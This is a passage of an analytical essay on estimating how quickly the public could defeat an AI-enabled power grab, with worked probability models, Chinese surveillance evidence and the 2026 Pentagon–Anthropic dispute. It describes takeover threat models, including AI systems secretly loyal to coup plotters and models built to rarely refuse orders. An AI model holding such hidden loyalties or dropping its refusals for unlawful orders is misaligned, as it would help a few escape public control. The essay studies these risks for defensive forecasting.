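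People may also fail to notice what is happening. Hadshar expects companies and governments to reveal little about what their AI can do, who controls the computing power and what deals they have made. Even well-informed people may struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power.

Other emergencies could distract people. Hadshar mentions war, unemployment and disputes over whether AI systems are sentient, which could all fill the news for far longer than a football match. She also thinks AI could make many of today's elite richer, which would give them less reason to resist.

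An analyst should adjust the estimate only once for each of these reasons. Speed makes entrenchment happen sooner, failure to notice lengthens the exposure lag or the time people take to judge, and distraction shortens the attention window. An analyst who has already chosen an early deadline because AI works fast should not also lengthen every lag for the same reason.

These arguments are about future AI. Hadshar said in December 2025 that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

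### Fewer people who can refuse

Forethought warns that rulers could replace soldiers and workers with AI. This would remove many of the opportunities for someone to refuse. Suppose a plan needs ten organisations to cooperate, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 89 percent. If AI reduces the number of organisations to three, that chance falls to 49 percent.

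Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Building military AI to stay neutral would therefore not be enough to prevent a coup.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the US Department of Defense asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

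The request may have had an innocent purpose, since an army has little use for a model that won't discuss weapons. But a model that rarely refuses lawful orders may also rarely refuse unlawful ones. No government has yet replaced enough of its soldiers and officials with AI to test Forethought's argument.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing contracts. They compared prefectures (administrative areas below the province) quarter by quarter.

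The researchers first asked whether unrest led local police and other security agencies to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. To test whether unrest caused the purchases, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the changes in unrest that they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm, for example, can affect whether people gather on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

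It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police bought more of it where there was more unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually goes with unrest and tested whether it had less effect in places with more of the technology. One standard deviation more police facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. If such weather would normally bring 20 extra episodes of unrest, it would bring 15 with the additional technology. When police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

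The last comparison makes it less likely that the cause was a richer or better-run local government. But the technology was not randomly assigned to police forces, so other differences between them could still explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in two of four versions of the analysis it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were public demands or threats, though the pattern was similar for all of them.

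These were mostly local episodes in an established dictatorship, so the study offers little evidence on whether cameras could stop a crowd of 200,000. Cameras could matter more at the beginning, when police can find and punish the first few protesters. In the earlier example, a 10 percent monthly chance of a spark meant a 44 percent chance of mass protest within six months. That falls to 35 percent if surveillance cuts the monthly chance by a quarter, and to 25 percent if surveillance halves it.

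The study also contains some evidence that AI can replace people who might refuse orders. A year after buying facial recognition, police forces were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol.

### Persuasion and AI-made political content

A ruler could also use AI to persuade people that nothing is wrong. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles on the same themes written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Agreement with the propaganda's claims was about 24 percent among people who read neither, 47 percent among those who read the originals, and 44 percent among those who read GPT-3's versions.

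Conversations with AI can also persuade people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to make models less accurate.

Both experiments measured opinions among people who had agreed to read or talk. Outside an experiment, people ignore most political messages, and opponents can use the same tools to reply. The effect on a public's judgement therefore depends heavily on who has the better AI and who controls what people see. Hadshar points out that obvious bias might be fairly harmless because people would stop using the biased systems. She worries more about bias too slight to make them leave.

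### Why the public might be faster

The breadth of the opposition is the strongest reason for optimism. The losers from a power grab would include much of the existing elite and the staff of every AI company except the leading one. Large numbers alone do not overcome free riding, but some of these people would lose so much that acting would be worthwhile even if nobody joined them. A rival company that expects to lose its whole business has far more reason to act than a citizen who would spend $10 to get back 5 cents.

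AI could also make it easier to find abuses and organise against them. The Australians who fought Robodebt needed a volunteer website to discover how many others had received the same letters. An AI system could compare thousands of these letters and find the faulty calculation within hours. Hadshar thinks such tools might let majorities act together faster than ever, and wants courts, legislators and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the government's. These benefits are still mostly hopes, and tools that help citizens coordinate could also help plotters.

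Governments also find it hard to deploy AI in complete secrecy. They have to sign contracts with companies, whose staff, lawyers and competitors may object, and Forethought expects close scrutiny of military systems. The document about refusal rates dates from around February 2026. A news organisation obtained it by suing under the Freedom of Information Act and published it in September, about seven months later, whereas the median secret surveillance programme took about seven years to come out. However, a company that secretly changes its own models needs no public contract, so nobody can use the Act to uncover the change.

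A failed attempt or a smaller abuse might also prepare people for a larger one, as memories of military rule helped South Koreans recognise martial law. Hadshar doubts this because people have not suddenly become sensible after earlier warnings. Governments also learn from such events, as the Georgian government did after its defeat in 2023.

### The 2026 dispute over military AI

The dispute that led many Americans to delete ChatGPT began in January 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading companies to agree.

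In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance, arguing that current law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. DW reports that the Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

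| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Axios reports the dispute | 0 |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses the department's terms | 11 |
| 27 February | OpenAI reaches its own agreement | 12 |
| 28 February | Americans delete ChatGPT in large numbers | 13 |
| 2 March | OpenAI announces extra limits on surveillance | 15 |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally labels Anthropic's AI a supply chain risk | 16 |
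| Late August | A federal judge in California rules against the government | About 190 |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the government | 222 |

Customers reacted within two weeks of the first report and one day of OpenAI's agreement, so this case shows no sign that AI slowed the public's reaction. OpenAI then changed its terms within three days. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new ban on domestic surveillance also covers the use of personal data bought from companies, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

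The change was a partial reversal. The department could still use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the principle Hegseth had wanted, and The Intercept (2026) questioned whether the additions would prevent domestic spying. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the two sides had not yet signed the revised agreement as of 3 March.

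The courts were slower and disagreed. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the California judge found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The Washington court, which considered a different law, ruled 2 to 1 that the department could exclude Anthropic's AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought officials reasonably feared the company might alter its model to stop it doing work they considered lawful and necessary.

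As AI takes over more of soldiers' and analysts' work, some of their power to refuse orders may pass to the companies that build it. Supporters of the government can reply that elected officials, not executives, should decide how an army uses its tools, and Amodei accepts that private companies do not make military decisions. A company that can disable an army's AI could stop an illegal order, but it could also abuse that power.

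A company's refusal also does little to stop a government that needs only one supplier. If four companies each have a 50 percent chance of refusing, and decide independently, all four refuse only about 6 percent of the time. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies, which makes it harder for one company to plant secret loyalties throughout an army. But a government with several suppliers can also more easily replace one that refuses.

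### How large the boycott was

The number of people deleting ChatGPT is a poor measure of how many stopped using it. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that the app's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on 28 February, but after the weekend were only 2 percent below the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 percent on 2 March. That day Anthropic's app, Claude, had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, although ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users.

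The organisers' own figures are less reliable. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reports that QuitGPT, the main boycott campaign, counted about 2.5 million pledges to leave ChatGPT, but in June Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) gave the campaign's total as 700,000. The two figures may count different kinds of pledge, and an analyst should not base an estimate on either.

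The boycott's campaigners objected both to surveillance and to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports President Trump. Some of those who left were probably opposing Trump, so the boycott is weak evidence that people will resist a leader of their own party.

The campaign did leave an organisation behind. Its organisers have since brought together more than 50 groups to oppose an AI industry election fund, according to Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*. Those groups could probably respond faster to another dispute, though they may find it harder to recruit people who see them as partisan.

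### Changing each interval

The table covers AI's likely effects on each interval and on the time to entrenchment.

| Interval | Likely effect of AI | Strength of the evidence | What would show this to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure lag | Longer for small secret plots, shorter for programmes that need outside contracts | Weak: a few disclosures and theoretical arguments | Outsiders regularly expose small plots within months, or major contracts stay secret for years |
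| Attention window | Probably shorter | Very weak: no direct measurements | Interest in disputes over AI and state power usually lasts more than four weeks |
| Time to judge | Longer if the rulers control the most persuasive AI, shorter if their critics have equally good AI | Good in experiments, weak in real politics | Supporters turn against leaders equally fast whoever controls the AI |
| Mobilisation lag | Longer under heavy police surveillance | Moderate for China, weak elsewhere | Unrest after similar triggers is as common where police have more AI |
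| Reversal lag | Longer, or no reversal, once rulers need few people | Theoretical | Strikes or protests defeat a government with largely automated forces |
| Time to entrenchment | Shorter | Theoretical | Elections and courts still remove leaders years after AI has taken over most government work |

To adjust the exposure lag for AI, the analyst should change its inputs, such as the number of people who know the secret and how often outsiders inspect the systems. Adding a separate delay for AI would count the smaller number of insiders twice. For an openly contracted programme, a reasonable range for the lag is six weeks to seven months, but that range is based on this one dispute.

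The four-week attention window can remain the central estimate. If a war or mass unemployment is likely at the same time, the analyst could raise the chance of the one-week case from 25 to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is a judgement, since nobody has measured how long people pay attention to such disputes during a crisis.

Where police use facial recognition widely, the Chinese results justify cutting the estimated monthly chance of mass protest by a quarter, or by half if the police also have dense camera networks. A smaller cut is safer in a democracy with independent courts, because protesters whom police identify there usually face less punishment. The estimates for petitions and boycotts need no such cut, though people may still avoid both if they fear losing a job or a benefit.

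The chance of reversal should depend on how many people the rulers still need. At present they need many, so the earlier estimate of one in five within a year, for cases where courts and legislatures can no longer overrule the leader, can stay the same. If AI could do most of the work of soldiers and officials, one in twenty would be a more cautious estimate. An analyst can track this change by estimating what share of soldiers and officials would have to refuse to work before the government gave way. If that share rises from a fifth to four-fifths, a strike by a fifth of them will no longer be enough to bring down the government.

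## Putting the intervals together in worked estimates

In the worked examples below, the public has about a 25 percent chance of defeating an open seizure of power within two years. Its chance of defeating a hidden plot, or a gradual expansion of AI surveillance, is about 1 percent. Many of the inputs are judgements, so an analyst should expect to replace them.

### The procedure

1. Describe the act: who carries it out, what power it gives them and whether the public can see it. Start the clock at the first step that gives the group unusual control.
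2. Estimate K, the time to entrenchment, from the same date.
3. Choose reference cases for each interval, and include some in which the public lost.
4. Write down a low, a middle and a high value for each interval.
5. Estimate the chance that each stage happens at all.
6. Add the times and multiply the chances.
7. Change one input at a time to find out which has the largest effect on the result.

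The result is the chance of effective opposition by a given date. Opposition counts as effective if the rulers have withdrawn the act or lost power by then, but not if it has only drawn a large crowd.

Step 6 needs a weight for each of the three values. A common method treats them as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so that one case in ten would be faster than the low value and one in ten slower than the high one. It weights them 25, 50 and 25 percent. Oil and gas companies use this method heavily, as well as a version weighted 30, 40 and 30, according to Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*. They warn that the 30-40-30 version can be inaccurate when a quantity is skewed, as reaction times are, because a few cases last for years. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, got better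 results from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, weighted 18.5, 63 and 18.5 percent. The examples here use 25-50-25 because it is easy to check by hand.

### An open seizure under emergency powers

A president declares an emergency, closes the legislature and orders the army to enforce the decree. The courts fail to stop it. The public sees the act immediately, so the exposure lag is zero.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Chance it happens | Basis |
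|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass protest | 1 hour | 1 day | 4 days | 90% | Times: evidence from six open power struggles. Chance: judgement |
| Reversal | 5 days | 6 months | 18 months | 30% within two years | Low value: evidence from coups that collapsed within a week. The rest: judgement |

Both stages happen in 27 percent of cases (90 percent of 30 percent). The 30 percent figure fits the earlier estimate that about one in five such seizures ends within a year.

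**One week.** Only the five-day reversal fits within a week, and only if the crowd gathers within a day, because taking four days to gather would bring the total to nine. The low and middle protest times have a combined weight of 75 percent and the low reversal time has a weight of 25 percent, which multiply to 18.75 percent. Multiplying that by 27 percent gives 5.1 percent.

**At three months,** the five-day reversal arrives in time however long the protest lag is, so the chance is 25 percent of 27 percent, or 6.8 percent.

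**Two years.** Every combination fits, so the chance is the full 27 percent.

Past cases suggest that 27 percent may be too high. A self-coup occurs when a leader already in office illegally seizes more power. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and found that more than four in five succeeded. Some of the others failed because legislators or party leaders resisted, but in this scenario the legislators and party leaders have already lost. However, protesters may later remove a leader whose self-coup succeeded at first.

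### A hidden plot with 50 insiders

The heads of an AI company and a few officials, 50 people in all, build a model secretly loyal to them and deploy it in government. The courts and legislature still function but have noticed nothing.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly leak rate for 50 insiders | 0.0122 | Weak evidence: one FBI scandal |
| Yearly rate of discovery by outsiders | 0.05 | Judgement |
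| Time from exposure to defeat | 1, 6 or 30 months | High value: evidence from the NSA's phone records programme. Others: judgement |
| Chance that the exposure includes convincing proof | 50% | Judgement |
| Chance that large-scale action follows | 50% | Judgement |
| Chance that the action succeeds | 50% | Judgement |

The leak rate comes from Grimes's model, with the higher of the two values for how often an insider talks. Adding the rate of discovery by outsiders gives a total exposure rate of 0.0622 a year, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−0.0622t). A single set of times covers both mobilisation and reversal because they would probably overlap.

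To win within two years, the public needs the exposure to come early enough to leave time for a response.

| Time from exposure to defeat | Weight | Latest useful exposure | Chance of exposure by then | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | Month 23 | 11.2% | 2.8% |
| 6 months | 50% | Month 18 | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 30 months | 25% | None | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 7.3 percent. The chance that all three remaining stages happen is 12.5 percent, so the chance of defeating the plot within two years is 0.9 percent. The chance within three months is 0.03 percent, because only the one-month response is fast enough and the exposure must come in the first two months. Within one week, the estimated chance is zero by this method.

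Known coup plots offer a rough check on the exposure rate. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281, or 24 percent, were conspiracies that never got as far as an attempt. In the model above, the plot has a 12 percent chance of exposure within two years. Using 24 percent instead would raise the chance of defeating it from 0.9 to 1.9 percent. The 24 percent figure may be too high, because the list cannot include undiscovered plots, and security services watch for coups more closely than anyone yet watches for secretly loyal AI.

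### A popular government that expands surveillance step by step

A government with solid public support passes a law every three months. The first lets police connect private cameras to a national network, the next lets AI search the recordings, and later ones add phone and benefit records. Each law is public, so the exposure lag is again zero.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Chance it happens | Basis |
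|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale opposition | 6 months | 12 months | 21 months | 30% | Low: evidence from Yeung's experiment, when the first violations were mild. High: evidence from the ACTA protests. Middle and chance: judgement |
| Formal limit | 4 months | 26 months | 51 months | 50% | Times: evidence from three campaigns against facial recognition. Chance: judgement |
| The limit ends the practice | – | – | – | 33% | Judgement |

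All three stages happen 5 percent of the time. The possible totals, in months from the first law, are:

| | Limit after 4 months (25%) | After 26 months (50%) | After 51 months (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition at month 6 (25%) | 10 | 32 | 57 |
| Opposition at month 12 (50%) | 16 | 38 | 63 |
| Opposition at month 21 (25%) | 25 | 47 | 72 |

Only the totals of 10 and 16 months fall within two years. Their combined weight is 18.75 percent, and 5 percent of that is 0.9 percent. No total falls within a week or three months.

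The analyst also needs to know how long such governments take to entrench themselves. *Incumbent takeovers*, a dataset by Baturo and Tolstrup, estimates how long leaders, elected or not, took to escape limits on their power, so it could supply values for K.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Scenario | Change | Two-year chance before | Two-year chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure | AI does most of the soldiers' work, so the chance of reversal after mass protest falls from 30% to 7.5% | 27% | 6.8% |
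| Open seizure | The first crowd takes ten times as long to gather | 27% | 27% |
| Hidden plot | 500 insiders instead of 50 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Hidden plot | Insiders leak at Grimes's lowest rate | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Hidden plot | Outsiders look ten times as hard, raising their discovery rate to 0.5 a year | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Small legal steps | The first law is severe, so opposition forms six months sooner | 0.9% | 1.3% |
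| Small legal steps | The limit covers every supplier and always ends the practice | 0.9% | 2.8% |

A slower first crowd would cut the one-week chance from 5.1 to 1.7 percent, but the crowd's speed has no effect on the two-year result. After an open seizure, the most important factor is whether the ruler still needs people who can refuse. In the hidden plot, outside inspection matters more than the number of insiders.

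A severe first law might also make people more likely to act at all. If the law made large-scale opposition start sooner and also raised its likelihood from 30 to 50 percent, the public's chance would be 2.1 percent.

The analyst turns these results into a risk by weighting them by K. Suppose the president in the first scenario has a 25 percent chance of becoming entrenched after a week, 50 percent after three months and 25 percent after two years. The public then reacts in time in 11.4 percent of cases (a quarter of 5.1, half of 6.8 and a quarter of 27), and too late in about 89 percent. With a 10 percent chance of an attempt and a 50 percent chance that institutions fail, the risk of a successful power grab is 4.4 percent, compared with 5 percent if the public never reacted.

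### Running the sum as a simulation

Using three values makes the arithmetic easy, but the results change in jumps. In the open seizure, the chance of success barely rises between one week and three months because the estimate includes no reversal times between five days and six months, although real reversals would fall in that gap.

A simulation fills it. In a spreadsheet or a short program, each run goes as follows:

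1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each stage. If it is above the stage's chance of happening, the public loses and the run ends.
2. Draw a time for each interval from a smooth curve through the low, middle and high values.
3. Draw a value for K in the same way.
4. Add the times and count a success if the total is less than K.

The estimate is the share of successes in 10,000 runs. If the true answer is 7 percent, chance will usually move the result by less than half a percentage point. Results below 1 percent need more runs, perhaps 100,000.

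Many analysts use triangular or PERT distributions, which require a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* reports that both cause significant errors and that curves set by a median tend to fit better. For reaction times, it is reasonable to join the three percentiles with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of time covers the same distance. On that scale, three months is about 80 percent of the way from five days (the 10th percentile) to six months (the median). The chance of a reversal time under three months is therefore about 42 percent (10 plus 80 percent of 40), rather than 25 percent. That raises the public's three-month chance from 6.8 to about 11 percent.

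A simulation can also link inputs. For example, strong trade unions would probably speed up both mobilisation and reversal, so the analyst can use the same random number to generate both durations. If the number of insiders changes during a plot, the program should use the corrected formula from Grimes.

### Common errors

An analyst who uses only famous successes such as South Korea, and leaves out failures such as Belarus, will overestimate how often the public wins. Even in South Korea, the public might have lost to a less amateurish attempt, according to GIGA, a German research institute. Comparing the forecast with a full count of cases helps correct this bias. A University of Essex thesis by Zhu lists 83 cases between 1945 and 2023 in which leaders tried to stay in office beyond their term by unconstitutional means, and 64 of them (77 percent) succeeded. All ten leaders who removed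 term limits succeeded, as did 26 of the 37 who changed the rules to allow their re-election, but none of the three who refused to accept an election defeat did. Zhu thinks that gradual steps with a legal appearance reduce open resistance. But leaders who cancelled elections or declared themselves president for life also succeeded every time, so Zhu concludes that a leader's control of the army, courts and legislature matters more than how legal the act looks.

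Another error is to count from disclosure instead of from the start. It is easy to recognise because day 0 of the forecast is the date of a news story. In the hidden plot, the public has a 9.4 percent chance of winning within two years of an exposure (75 percent of 12.5 percent), but a tenth of that chance when counting from the start of the plot.

Some forecasts treat noticing a threat as if it were the same as stopping it. They end with news coverage or a protest and don't estimate how likely reversal is or how long it would take. In the third scenario, anyone can read the surveillance laws on the day they pass, yet the public almost always fails to get them reversed.

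Adding up stages that overlap makes the public look slower than it is. If a total is longer than any complete case on the analyst's list, its stages may overlap. The third scenario probably has this fault, because its times for winning a limit run from the start of organised opposition, and lawyers can sue before crowds form. If campaigners organised on the day of the first law, the totals would be 4, 26 and 51 months, and the two-year chance would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 percent.

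Finally, a forecast may give one date with no spread. Adding the middle values in the third scenario gives 38 months, but the public wins within two years in nearly one in five of the cases where all the stages happen. Specialists have made this mistake too. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) reports that most forecasts of armed conflict were single numbers with no measure of uncertainty, and it invited researchers to forecast deaths as probability distributions instead.

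### How accurate forecasts of protest and crisis are

The best protest forecasts give only days of warning. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that predicted protests in ten Latin American countries from news, social media, food prices and other public data. The system sent its forecasts to outside evaluators before the events. In its third year, 87 percent of its forecasts matched a real event, and it predicted 79 percent of the events that took place. On average, the forecasts came 9.8 days before the press reported the event.

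Much of this success came from announcements, because organisers of large protests have to publish a time and place, which the system could find. It did worse with protests that sprang from sudden anger. In June 2013 a rise in bus fares started the largest protests in Brazil's recent history, and the system missed the beginning, though it predicted the later growth. It also predicted a nationwide protest in Mexico on 1 December 2014 but badly underestimated its size, perhaps because people wrote the date as a hashtag that the software could not read.

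Muthiah and colleagues conclude that forecasters can know why people might protest without knowing when. Forecasters often cannot tell which event will set off a protest. In an earlier evaluation, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), the share of forecasts that matched a real event ranged from 45 to 100 percent across countries.

Forecasts for a whole year are less reliable. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) trained computer models on data up to 2008 and tested them on later years. Their best model ranked a country that had an unarmed uprising in a given year as more at risk than one that did not about 83 percent of the time. For armed conflict, the figure was 98 percent.

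The model estimated a 97.5 percent chance of an unarmed uprising in Morocco in 2011 and a 50.7 percent chance in Egypt, and both countries had one during that year's Arab uprisings. But it estimated only 0.3 percent for Tunisia, 0.2 percent for Bahrain and 0.1 percent for Jordan, which also had uprisings. If those three estimates had been right and the uprisings independent of one another, the chance of all three would have been about 6 in a billion. The uprisings were not independent, because protesters in one country encouraged those in the next. Analysts should rarely accept an estimate below 1 percent from such a model.

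A model can also rank places well and still raise many false alarms. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) forecast armed conflict up to 36 months ahead and scored 0.93 on ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its average precision, which measures the share of flagged places that really have conflict, was only 0.27. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes a similar problem with ViEWS, a leading system that predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares along one stretch of the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023. Seven of those squares had that many deaths.

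### How wide the ranges should be

All these systems learned from hundreds or thousands of past events. An estimate of the public's response to an AI-enabled power grab is based on a handful of loosely similar events, so its ranges should be wider.

A range that runs from the fastest to the slowest case on a short list is too narrow. If a new case resembles the old ones, the chance that it is faster or slower than all of them is 2 / (n + 1), where n is the number of old cases. With six old cases, that chance is 29 percent. The three facial recognition campaigns took between 4 and 51 months, so a fourth would have a 50 percent chance of falling outside that range. The analyst should therefore set the low value below the fastest case and the high value above the slowest.

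The chances of each stage need ranges too. The table shows the two-year results with every chance at the low end of a plausible range, then with every chance at the high end. The times stay the same.

| Scenario | Ranges for the stages (judgement) | Central result | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure | Mass protest 70–95%, reversal 10–50% | 27% | 7–48% |
| Hidden plot | Proof, action and success 25–75% each | 0.9% | 0.1–3% |
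| Small legal steps | Opposition 10–50%, limit 30–70%, limit works 20–60% | 0.9% | 0.1–4% |

An analyst who is too hopeful about one stage is probably too hopeful about the others, so it is safer to report the full range alongside the central figure. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out and these ranges would be too wide.
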